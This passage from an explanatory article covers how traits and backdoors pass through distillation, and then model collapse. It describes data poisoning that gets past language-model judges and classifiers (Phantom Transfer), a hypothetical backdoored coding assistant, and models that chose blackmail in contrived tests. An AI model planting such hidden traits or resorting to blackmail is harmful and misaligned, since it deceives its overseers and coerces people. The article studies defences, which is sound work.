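This changes if the company alters the answers or how it gets them. For example, keeping only the most typical answers reduces their variety. Using a system prompt is riskier because the prompted assistant behaves like a different teacher with the same weights, as in the owl experiments. If the company tells the assistant to act as a very cautious engineer while it writes the repair set, the student may become more cautious in areas unrelated to code.

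The theorem is more worrying for a company that still has the model from before the poisoned fine-tuning and trains that clean model on the assistant's filtered answers. The two models share a starting point, and Δ_T now includes every change the fine-tuning made, along with whatever produces "# the heron approves". The theorem does not show that the backdoor would return, since the student could move towards the teacher mostly by getting better at code. However, the homeopathic learning experiments described earlier show that number lists can carry even a trait that appears only for one user.

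A trait may transfer more weakly when the teacher acquired it through fine-tuning, as a poisoned model does. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* notes that most experiments instead use system prompts or steering vectors to give the teacher its trait, and that one group found less of the trait in students when the teacher had learned it by fine-tuning.

The same algebra could also help the defender. If the poisoned assistant is trained on answers generated by the clean original, Δ_T points from the poisoned weights to the clean ones, so a small step towards the original's outputs cannot move the assistant further from the clean weights in that direction. This is an inference from the theorem, not an experimental result. The repair may fail if the earlier fine-tuning moved the weights a long way, and it would also tend to undo the useful part of that fine-tuning.

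### Preferences that survive filtering and paraphrasing

Phantom Transfer shows that traits can pass through training data even when the teacher comes from another model family, a choice that would prevent subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues gave a teacher model a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, had it answer everyday instructions briefly, and removed answers that referred to the preferred subject. They then trained other models on the remaining answers and asked each one 50 versions of "Name your favourite …".

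The table gives the percentage of answers that named the planted favourite when the teacher was the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3. The students were GPT-4.1 (before the slash) and GPT-4.1 Mini (after it), whose sizes OpenAI has not published. Students of a clean teacher almost never named it.

| Planted favourite | 10% of data removed at random | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
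|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 / 66 | 66 / 46 | 44 / 32 |
| Reagan | 80 / 78 | 64 / 68 | 60 / 24 |
| Stalin | 33 / 59 | 22 / 55 | 8 / 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 / 36 | 56 / 32 | 44 / 52 |
| Mean | 57 / 60 | 52 / 50 | 39 / 33 |

The judge, a language model, was told the planted favourite, the method and the teacher, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Judges given similar information caught every example in four other attacks, so the low rate was not simply the result of a poor judge. A small classifier trained on real samples of the poison did better on average but failed in three of the four cases. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it stopped the Stalin preference completely but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

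On average, paraphrasing removed about a third of the effect in GPT-4.1 and nearly half in GPT-4.1 Mini. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which seems too pessimistic. Each individual figure comes from only 50 questions and could easily be off by 10 points or more, but the averages are more reliable. Still, a company would not consider the problem solved if its repaired assistant named the same favourite a third of the time.

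The preference also reached students from other families. After training on Gemma-3's answers, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so 74% of the time. The results were hard to predict, though. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the student most closely related to the teacher, named Reagan only 6% of the time.

The shared-start theorem cannot explain this. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar associations between wording and subjects from similar text, so slightly British phrasing might push any of them towards Britain. One answer that the judge removed from the British set listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, and the judge may well have missed milder examples. If this is right, the clues are visible in principle but too faint and scattered for a filter to catch.

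The prompts also affected how often the students named Catholicism. They named it more than half the time after training on answers to 5,000 of the most open-ended requests, but less than 20% of the time after training on answers to 5,000 moderately open-ended ones. An open-ended request leaves the teacher more room to express a preference. Answers to narrow coding requests probably pass on the teacher's traits less strongly, though Draganov and colleagues did not test code.

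They also found that the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. Two thousand poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the pre-training backdoors of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, a fixed number of documents was enough. The finding suggests that a company could weaken a teacher model's influence by mixing in answers from other sources.

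In the simple version of the attack, where the student's preference was unconditional, asking it direct questions afterwards detected a problem in every evaluation. The same method also falsely detected a problem in 30% of evaluations of a clean model, and it did much worse when the preference for Catholicism depended on a mention of Reagan.

### Traits that nobody planted

Phantom Transfer is an attack, but teachers also pass on faults that nobody planted, so a company that trusts its teacher is still at risk. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced two such faults in Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

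The researchers trained the model on answers to 10,000 prompts. Two faults, date confusion and blackmail, appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared when other models had answered the same prompts. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect on the date confusion, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed it. Similarly, dropping 540 prompts that involved role-play had almost no effect on the blackmail, but replacing Gemini's answers to them removed it.

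In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy found similar results with open models, using about 20,000 prompts and pairing teachers with students from different model families. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 chose blackmail almost every time in the test. After learning from its answers, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model chose blackmail 26% of the time, up from 5%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but having another model answer them reduced it to 9%.

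Political censorship was even harder to filter out. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square about 44% of the time. Training raised the rate in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from about 1% to 35%, even though Conmy had removed the only four of the 20,000 examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. When Conmy then added 660 questions about China, the rate fell to about 5% with honest answers from a Gemma model and rose to 48% with Qwen's own answers.

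Deleting a prompt leaves the student with no example of what to do in that situation, so it probably falls back on the general character of the other answers. A replacement answer shows it the right behaviour there. Corrective examples work for much the same reason. This suggests the company should put its effort into good answers to requests that bring out the problem, rather than into a stricter filter for everything else.

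Traits do not always transfer between model families. Gemma 4's tendency to blackmail did not transfer to Qwen3.5-9B-Base at all. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, did transfer from Gemma to that model even after filtering, but only weakly, with an average score of 0.68 out of 10.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, report a clear counterexample. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls. They trained American models on its answers to improve the models' financial reasoning, and none became more censored than the untouched base model. The authors work for CTGT, which offers such models and so has an interest in the result. But the finding is plausible, because answers about finance leave much less room for a teacher's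 politics than answers to 20,000 varied requests.

### Replacing a few of the answers

If a small part of the data carries most of a trait, the company might only need to replace that part. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this idea in *GhostBusters* in November 2026, using the Phantom Transfer data. They report a method that compares the poisoned data with clean data to identify the planted trait, without prior knowledge of what that trait is.

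The figures for removing the trait come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the research, so they should be read with some caution. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was both teacher and student, and each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart. Replacing 1% of the poisoned answers, about 40, with their clean counterparts reportedly cut the rate at which the student mentioned the favourite from 63% to 31%.

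Most of the difference came from which answers were replaced. The new selection method gave 31%, compared with 37% for an existing method that estimates each example's influence, 54% for a language-model judge, and 61% for random replacement. It would be surprising if 40 answers really accounted for half of a preference that no filter could find.

Barlark reports that Rosser and colleagues attach serious caveats to this result. Their methods were slow and expensive, and would be hard to apply to the largest models. Some of the benefit of swapping came from adding clean data, since random swaps also helped. They call Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favourable test, and their early results in more realistic settings were negative. Removing the trait also required knowing what it was, and a real company would not have a clean version of each suspicious answer ready to swap in. For now, the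 result is better evidence about where the trait sits in this dataset than about how to repair a real model.

### Distilling a suppressed model into new weights

Distillation can also fail to pass on a trait, which helps a defender who wants to remove it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues began by showing why good behaviour alone isn't enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's output probabilities until the two were almost indistinguishable.

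The bilingual model, which had been trained to imitate the control, relearned Korean much faster than the control did when both were fine-tuned on it. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same control, learned Korean about as slowly as the control. The two imitators had learned the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. By the relearning test described earlier, the bilingual model had only suppressed its Korean.

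A defender has no such control to imitate, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary unlearned model:

1. They suppressed the unwanted ability with an existing unlearning method. One method, for example, trains the model to give nearly uniform probabilities on Korean text while keeping its English.
2. They trained a student with random weights to match the suppressed model's outputs on unlabelled pre-training text.

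The students were much harder to retrain in the unwanted ability than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model that had never learned it. This was also true when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division and the model was meant to keep addition and subtraction. The teacher's quality mattered. One unlearning method left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method, and that teacher's student gained less protection against retraining.

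Training from random weights is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. The weights stay the same when α is 0, and the student starts from scratch when both α and β are 1. Larger values of α made the ability harder to relearn but required more training. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

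That saving is modest. Because the coding company's poison arrived in a small fine-tuning set, the company could rerun the fine-tuning with far less compute. UNDO makes more sense when the poison was in the pre-training data and nobody can find it. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* makes the related point that imitating a model takes less compute than training the original, so a developer who already plans to distil a model could add an unlearning step first with little extra compute.

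UNDO did less well on a more realistic test, which tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. It made that knowledge harder to recover, but general-knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training.

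They did not test backdoors. A fresh student should be even less likely to acquire one, because it never learns what "marmalade turbine" does unless the phrase appears in its training prompts. But if the suppressed model still responded to an untested version of the phrase, and that version appeared in the prompts, the student would learn to respond to it too.

### How both results can be true

A student model can pick up its teacher's preference for owls from data that contain only numbers, but Lee and colleagues' students did not recover their teachers' suppressed Korean from ordinary text. The starting weights explain part of this difference. In the owl experiments, the student started from the same weights as the teacher, so training on numbers could still move it towards preferring owls. Lee and colleagues used newly initialized students, which did not share their teachers' starting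 weights.

This doesn't explain Phantom Transfer or Conmy's results, in which the teacher and student came from different model families. In those experiments, the teacher still had the trait when it wrote the data, and probably showed faint signs of it across thousands of answers. The suppressed model produced almost no Korean, so a student with new weights had little to copy. A tendency such as liking Reagan is also much simpler than a language, so a student may need far fewer clues to acquire it.

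A student with unrelated weights can therefore inherit behavior that appears in its teacher's outputs, even when it is too faint for a filter to detect. It is much less likely to inherit behavior the teacher is capable of but doesn't show. The student is unlikely to learn the heron comment from a suppressed assistant, because that assistant never writes it. It could more easily pick up a slight general tendency towards insecure code, because every answer might show a little of that tendency.

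The partly damaged students in UNDO fall between these cases, since with α at 0.6 they keep 40% of the suppressed weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased subliminal transfer. Its setup differed from UNDO's, so this does not show that UNDO passes on hidden traits, but it is not safe to assume that a little noise prevents it.

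### Choosing who writes the answers

If the company plans to repair the poisoned assistant itself, and the heron comment is its only fault, the assistant's own answers are a reasonable choice of training data. They cannot teach it much that it doesn't already do, as long as it writes them without special instructions.

If the assistant may also have become worse in general, training it on its own answers would preserve any damage. A trusted model from another family is then a better source of answers, especially for the requests that bring out the fault. Conmy's 660 honest answers and Google DeepMind's replacements both support this. The trusted model will have its own faults, so the company should choose one whose ordinary behaviour it would accept in the assistant, and test the retrained assistant for those faults as well as for the heron comment. For a repair of only 200 corrective examples,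 the company could also have programmers write or check every answer.

If the company instead trains a different set of weights, it should avoid using the clean model that the suspect assistant came from as the student, because that pairing carries the risk the theorem describes. A pre-trained student from another model family would not share the assistant's starting weights, and would cost far less than training from random weights. None of the experiments described here applied the re-poisoning test to such a student trained on a repaired model's answers.

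## Model collapse under repeated training on a model's own outputs

A repair normally involves one round of training on model-written data. Suppose the coding company instead trains each new version of its assistant on the previous version's answers. Errors in those answers then enter the new version's training data, and they can build up from version to version even if nobody poisoned the data.

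In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this process model collapse and distinguish an early form from a late one. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, such as knowledge of a little-used programming language. In late collapse, its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less. The early form is easier to miss because common requests still get good answers.

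Model collapse needs no attacker, unlike data poisoning. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also distinguish it from subliminal learning, which takes only one round of training and can pass on a harmless trait. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from having one fixed model rewrite a text repeatedly, which changes no weights.

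### Eight meanings of the term

Researchers use "model collapse" to mean different outcomes. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some only implied. In the table, "error" means the average loss on real data.

| Sense | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic error | Error rises quickly and by a lot, though papers often don't say how much |
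| Any added error | Error is higher than it would be with real data alone |
| Unbounded error | Error keeps growing without limit over the generations |
| Vanishing variety | The variance of the outputs falls towards zero |
| Changed scaling law | Extra data no longer reduces error at the rate expected with real data |
| Lost or merged categories | Whole kinds of content disappear or blend together |
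| Lost tails | Rare content disappears |
| Invented content | Models produce things that the real data would not contain |

Some papers average results over many training runs, while others study what happens in almost every individual run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for the second approach because a company can usually afford to train a large model only once. The choice makes a difference even in the simplest example.

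### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest example replaces the language model with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only a mean μ and a variance σ². Each generation draws *n* samples from the current curve, fits a new curve to them, and throws the old data away. Shumailov and colleagues' theory makes the same assumption that only the newest data survive. (The original paper misprinted the condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed it.)

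Maximum likelihood chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its mean is the sample average x̄, and its variance is

s² = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This tends to be too small, because x̄ comes from the samples themselves and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. The exact relation is

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n · (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals nσ². The second equals σ², because the average of *n* samples has variance σ²/n. The expected new variance is therefore (n − 1)σ²/n, or (1 − 1/n)σ². The next generation starts from this smaller variance and loses the same fraction again, so after *t* generations the expected variance is

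(1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ²

With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias in the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. For example, suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but an increase and a decrease together multiply the variance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After many generations, a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant, while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) also proves that the expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically even with the correction.

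The 37% is an average over runs, but a typical run without the correction keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 generations. With the correction, a typical run keeps about 36%.

Variance shrinks much more slowly with more data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before the variance vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation, so a million samples per generation would delay this for something like a million generations. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves that the variance need not vanish if the sample size grows faster than linearly from one generation to the next, for instance by doubling each time.

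Each refit also moves the mean by a random amount. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the current curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes entirely from the movement of the mean, not from the lost variance, so the proof concerns a different sense of collapse from the two that Shumailov and colleagues define. Ott adds that in almost every individual run the mean eventually settles, because its steps get smaller as the variance falls.

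### How rare items disappear

A second simple model copies frequencies. It records how often each item appears in its training data and then produces items at those rates. If an item has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 misses it with probability

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the sample omits the item, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it cannot return. If the sample includes the item, it can still be lost in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Its average frequency over many runs stays at 1 in 1,000 because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives.

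More frequent items last longer. Suresh and colleagues prove that an item with λ occurrences in the original data survives *k* generations with probability at least

1 − exp(−λ/k)

If 10 of the coding company's 10,000 original examples concern an old programming language, there is at least a 63% chance that some trace of them will remain after ten generations.

If this process continues long enough, it removes every item except one, and each item's chance of being the last is its original frequency. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the expected time until then is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. By that estimate, with roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is a good reason not to worry about total collapse, but it is less reassuring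 about early collapse, because an item expected to appear once per dataset has a 37% chance of being missed whatever the dataset's size.

Unlike a model that only copies frequencies, a real language model gives every token some probability and can often produce a rare phrase by generalizing from related text, so a phrase that disappears from the training data may still return. If the company starts each version from the same pre-trained model, that model may also still be able to write code in the old programming language.

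### Three sources of error

The Gaussian and the frequency model include only sampling error. This error arises because each generation is fitted to a finite sample, and it shrinks to zero as the sample size goes to infinity. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other sources of error.

Limited capacity means the model cannot represent the data exactly, no matter how many examples it is trained on. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate humps puts a lot of probability in the empty gap between them. On its own, this error occurs only in the first generation, because a second bell curve can represent the output of the first exactly.

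Training error comes from the learning procedure, including the choice of objective and the tendencies of the optimiser. It would remain even with unlimited data and capacity, and it can recur in every generation. *ForTIFAI* (2025) illustrates the effect of imperfect fitting by adding random noise to each estimate of a Gaussian. The curve moved away from the original much faster than with sampling error alone.

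The way a company collects the outputs also matters. Sampling at a low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, which removes rare content from the data before training begins.

### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested for model collapse in OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations, in five separate runs.

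In one setting, models after the first trained on none of the original data. The paper gives the resulting loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from the 2023 version, say that perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which better fits a rise from 20 to 28. In the other setting, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

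The text deteriorated more obviously. Given a passage about who designed English church towers, the first model wrote about churches. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers penalised repeated text to try to rule out repetition as the cause, but this doubled the perplexity.

Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that only the latter counts as collapse, in the sense of invented content. This seems slightly harsh, because early collapse would also appear as a shift towards likely text.

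The experiment does not show that sampling error caused the shift, though. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it would favour common text even if the model had learned the articles perfectly. They also didn't test larger models, citing the environmental impact of training them.

The founding work on images is *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023; conference version 2024), by Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues. MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), Alemohammad and colleagues proved that variance shrinks when a training loop contains only synthetic data. Ott's result adds the condition that the samples must not grow too quickly.

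Schaeffer and colleagues report an experiment in which StyleGAN2, an image generator, was trained on photographs of faces, and the generated images accumulated in the training data from one generation to the next. Image quality was measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated and real images have more similar statistical features. The distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

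Alemohammad and colleagues called the result collapse because the images were worse than with real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later looked at the same curve and concluded that accumulating data had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing. The two groups agreed on the measurements but defined collapse differently. A company that needs good images would care about the doubling of the error under either definition.

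### Strong model collapse

Model collapse can also mean that adding more training data stops improving the model. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even when only a small share of the data, such as 1%, is synthetic. The result applies to a single model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, so it doesn't depend on repeated generations of training.

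They study linear regression, which predicts a number *y* from a list of inputs *x*. In the real data, y = x·w plus noise. In the synthetic data, y = x·(w + δ) plus noise, where δ is the mismatch between the two rules. If a share *p* of the examples is synthetic and data are plentiful, the best fit is a weighted average of the two rules:

(1 − p) · w + p · (w + δ) = w + p · δ

Its prediction error on real data is then p² · ‖δ‖², if the inputs are independent and have variance 1. More data reduces the error from noise but doesn't change this term, as long as the synthetic share stays the same. The full theorem also covers smaller datasets and adds a third term to the usual bias and variance terms.

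The word "strong" means only that the error has a floor, which may be low. If training on synthetic data alone gave an error of 1, a 50% share of synthetic data would leave an error of 0.25, a 10% share 0.01, and a 1% share 0.0001. A company would notice an error of 0.0001 only after every other source of error had become extremely small.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The synthetic share does not shrink as the dataset grows.
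- The synthetic answers keep the same average mismatch however many there are, which would not hold if someone checked and corrected them.
- The models are linear, or use a simplified form of neural network in which random weights transform the inputs and only the last layer learns.

Dohmatob and colleagues also treat any data that differ from the test distribution as synthetic. By that definition, careless human labelling could create the same error floor.

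In the simplified networks, larger models generally lost more performance when the synthetic data were poor. The theory predicts that larger models can instead lose less once they have more adjustable features than training examples, although they still lose some. Experiments with GPT-2 language models reportedly confirmed the theory. Another language model had written the stories used in those experiments, so "real" data there means only the data that the test treats as correct.

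### Tests on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters

*SynthSentry* (2026) cites later studies in which code models got worse after repeated training on their own outputs, and in which language models stayed fluent but became less factually reliable. However, a 2026 experiment suggests that some rapid collapses come from an avoidable fault in how researchers generate the data.

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) tested eight pre-trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. Liu and Han kept 2,100 of the continuations and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured variety in each generation as the share of four-word sequences that were unique.

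Text generation involves random draws, and programs usually make these repeatable by starting from a number called a seed. The widely used program vLLM draws a random number *q* for every possible token and picks the token with the highest ratio p/q, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. A small draw *x* therefore favours a token. Averaged over the other tokens' draws, the program picks it with probability

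exp(−x · (1 − p)/p)

A token with a probability of 10% and a draw of 0.05 has a 64% chance of selection. This is harmless if each prompt gets its own draws, because the token's chance of selection averages exactly 10% over all draws. But when a researcher gives one seed to a whole batch, vLLM uses the same draws for every prompt, and the favoured token appears in many unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts makes the token more probable. If its probability rises to 30% and the next generation repeats the same draws, its chance of selection rises to 89%.

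Liu and Han separated the two parts of this fault in two StableLM models. The table shows the percentage of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations. All the starting values were at least 98%.

| Random draws | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every prompt, repeated every generation | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| Same for every prompt, new every generation | 95.5 | 98.1 |
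| Different for each prompt, repeated every generation | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Different for each prompt, new every generation | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Models lost variety rapidly only when draws were both shared and repeated across generations. Seven of the eight models did so under the faulty setting, and all seven kept at least 98% of their variety with separate, fresh draws. Sharing new draws in each generation still carried some risk. After eight generations, one phrase appeared in 15% of StableLM-3B's samples and another in 30% of Minitron-4B's.

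The fault also damaged the model's weights. When Liu and Han took the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model from the faulty setting and gave each prompt its own seed, 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had filled every sample before. A company that discovers the fault late therefore can't fix the model just by changing the seeds.

At least one published study had a similar problem. Liu and Han examined data from Kazdan and colleagues' experiments with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in which the program received 64 identical empty prompts at a time with shared seeds. In one generation's training data, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han do not claim that this changed the study's conclusions, and they did not check how many other reports of rapid collapse had the same cause. Shared seeds are unlikely to explain the OPT-125m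 results, because ordinary beam search makes no random draws.

Even with the fault removed, five of the eight models drifted slowly under repeated training. After three generations, the perplexity of their text, measured by a separate model, had risen by between a third and about 100%. Liu and Han consider this consistent with the gradual build-up of error that the theory describes.

The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B wrote jumbled words by the second generation, and by the third, 93% of its samples contained long runs of symbols. Two Qwen models, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, deteriorated more slowly, producing word lists and sudden changes of language. The measure of unique sequences in their output stayed high because nonsense rarely repeats, but perplexity rose. A company that trains repeatedly on its assistant's answers should therefore check both whether the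 text still makes sense and how varied it is.

These experiments cover only a few generations, and most settings were run only once. Liu and Han also used one fine-tuning recipe for all the models and did not test whether another recipe would have kept the three coherent.

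## When training on self-generated data does not cause collapse

Most collapse results assume that each model trains only on the output of the model before it. The coding company can instead keep training on its clean examples, check the answers its assistant writes, and stop after one round. Each of these steps reduces the risk of collapse but does not eliminate it.

### Adding synthetic data without discarding the old

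*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of models. Under replacement, each model trains only on the newest synthetic data. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original real data and all the synthetic data generated so far.

The difference is easiest to see in a model that estimates a single average. Suppose the first estimate, from a batch of real data, has an expected squared error of one unit. Each later model receives a new batch of the same size, drawn around the previous estimate Yₜ₋₁. The average of that batch is Yₜ₋₁ + Uₜ, where Uₜ is a fresh sampling error worth another unit. Under replacement, this average becomes the new estimate, so the error reaches *n* units after *n* models. Under accumulation, the new batch makes up only 1/t of the data:

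Yₜ = [ (t − 1) · Yₜ₋₁ + (Yₜ₋₁ + Uₜ) ] / t = Yₜ₋₁ + Uₜ / t

The squared error therefore grows by only 1/t² at each step, and the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten models, the error is 10 units under replacement and about 1.55 under accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same result for linear regression, where one unit equals σ²d/(T − d − 1) for *d* inputs, *T* examples per batch and noise of variance σ².

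"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, pre-trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each generation started from new random weights. When each model's training data was replaced with the previous model's output, the loss on held-out stories rose over the generations, and the eighth-generation model with 125 million parameters produced non-words such as "possibilitant". When the output of each model was instead added to the existing data, the loss stayed level or fell. Adding data worked less well for an image generator, whose error still rose slowly and whose faces lost details such as glasses.

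Accumulation bounds the error but does not reduce it. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the averaging example, a learner that ignored all the synthetic data would keep its error at one unit forever. With accumulation, the error ends up 64% higher. If nobody checks the outputs and no new information comes in, keeping the old data limits the damage, but the synthetic data contribute nothing.

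### Limited budgets and contaminated data

One objection to accumulation is that it takes more compute, since the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. This also makes the comparison with replacement unfair. As a control, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained each model only on synthetic data from its predecessor, but increased the size of the training set to match accumulation. The language models still got worse, though more slowly than with a fixed-size set. In the regression, the error grew as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. Keeping the old data therefore helps more than just adding the same amount of new synthetic data.

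This control still lets the training set grow, so it doesn't help a company with a fixed training budget. For the averaging example, we can calculate the error when each model trains on a fixed-size random sample from the growing pool. The table compares the options, with errors given as multiples of the first model's error.

| Training data for each model | Error after ten models | If the series continues |
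|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 10 | Grows in proportion to the number of models |
| Newest model's output only, in a growing set | 2.93 | Keeps growing, ever more slowly |
| Fixed-size sample from the whole pool | 2.65 | Stays below 3 |
| Whole pool | 1.55 | Stays below 1.65 |
| Original real data only | 1 | Stays at 1 |

The error can therefore stay bounded with a fixed budget, at least for a simple average. But only about a tenth of the tenth model's sample would be real, so rare content could still disappear. A company could avoid this by reserving a fixed share of each training set for its real examples.

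Another objection is that the "real" data may themselves contain model output. In the averaging problem that Amin and colleagues analyse, each new batch mixes fresh real data with output from the latest model, and the learner can't tell them apart, so it weights everything equally. By their formula, if every batch has the same sampling noise, the error after ten batches is 0.10 units with no synthetic data, 0.33 with half, 1.12 with 90%, and 1.55 when everything after the first batch is synthetic. The error falls roughly as fast as it would with real data alone until the synthetic share exceeds a half, after which it falls more slowly.

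The results are worse for classification. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the pooled data. Amin and colleagues prove that once more than half of each new batch carries the previous model's labels, this method can stop improving, even on a problem as simple as finding the cut-off between two groups of numbers. This is probably because the previous model's wrong labels outnumber the right ones wherever it made mistakes. Other algorithms can still learn the correct rule whatever the share of model-generated labels, but the proof doesn't cover how much computing they would need.

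Keeping all the original data would be a problem for the coding company, because 100 of its 10,000 examples are poisoned and contain "marmalade turbine". It should accumulate only data it has reason to trust.

### Keeping only outputs that pass a check

A check can add information that the model lacks. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the check has to be for a simple classifier with two labels and unlimited data. Let *p* be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the check passes a correct label, and ψ the chance that it passes a wrong one. Correct labels remain in the majority if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or

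p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If the generator's error rate is below the breakdown point, the trained classifier becomes perfect, and if it is above, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. Without any check, correct and wrong labels are kept at the same rate, and the breakdown point is 0.5. A check that passes 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 0.75, so even a generator that is wrong 70% of the time would produce usable data.

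Real models don't change so abruptly, but the same pattern appeared when Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space.) The model was correct to within 1% on 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time, so the model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first.

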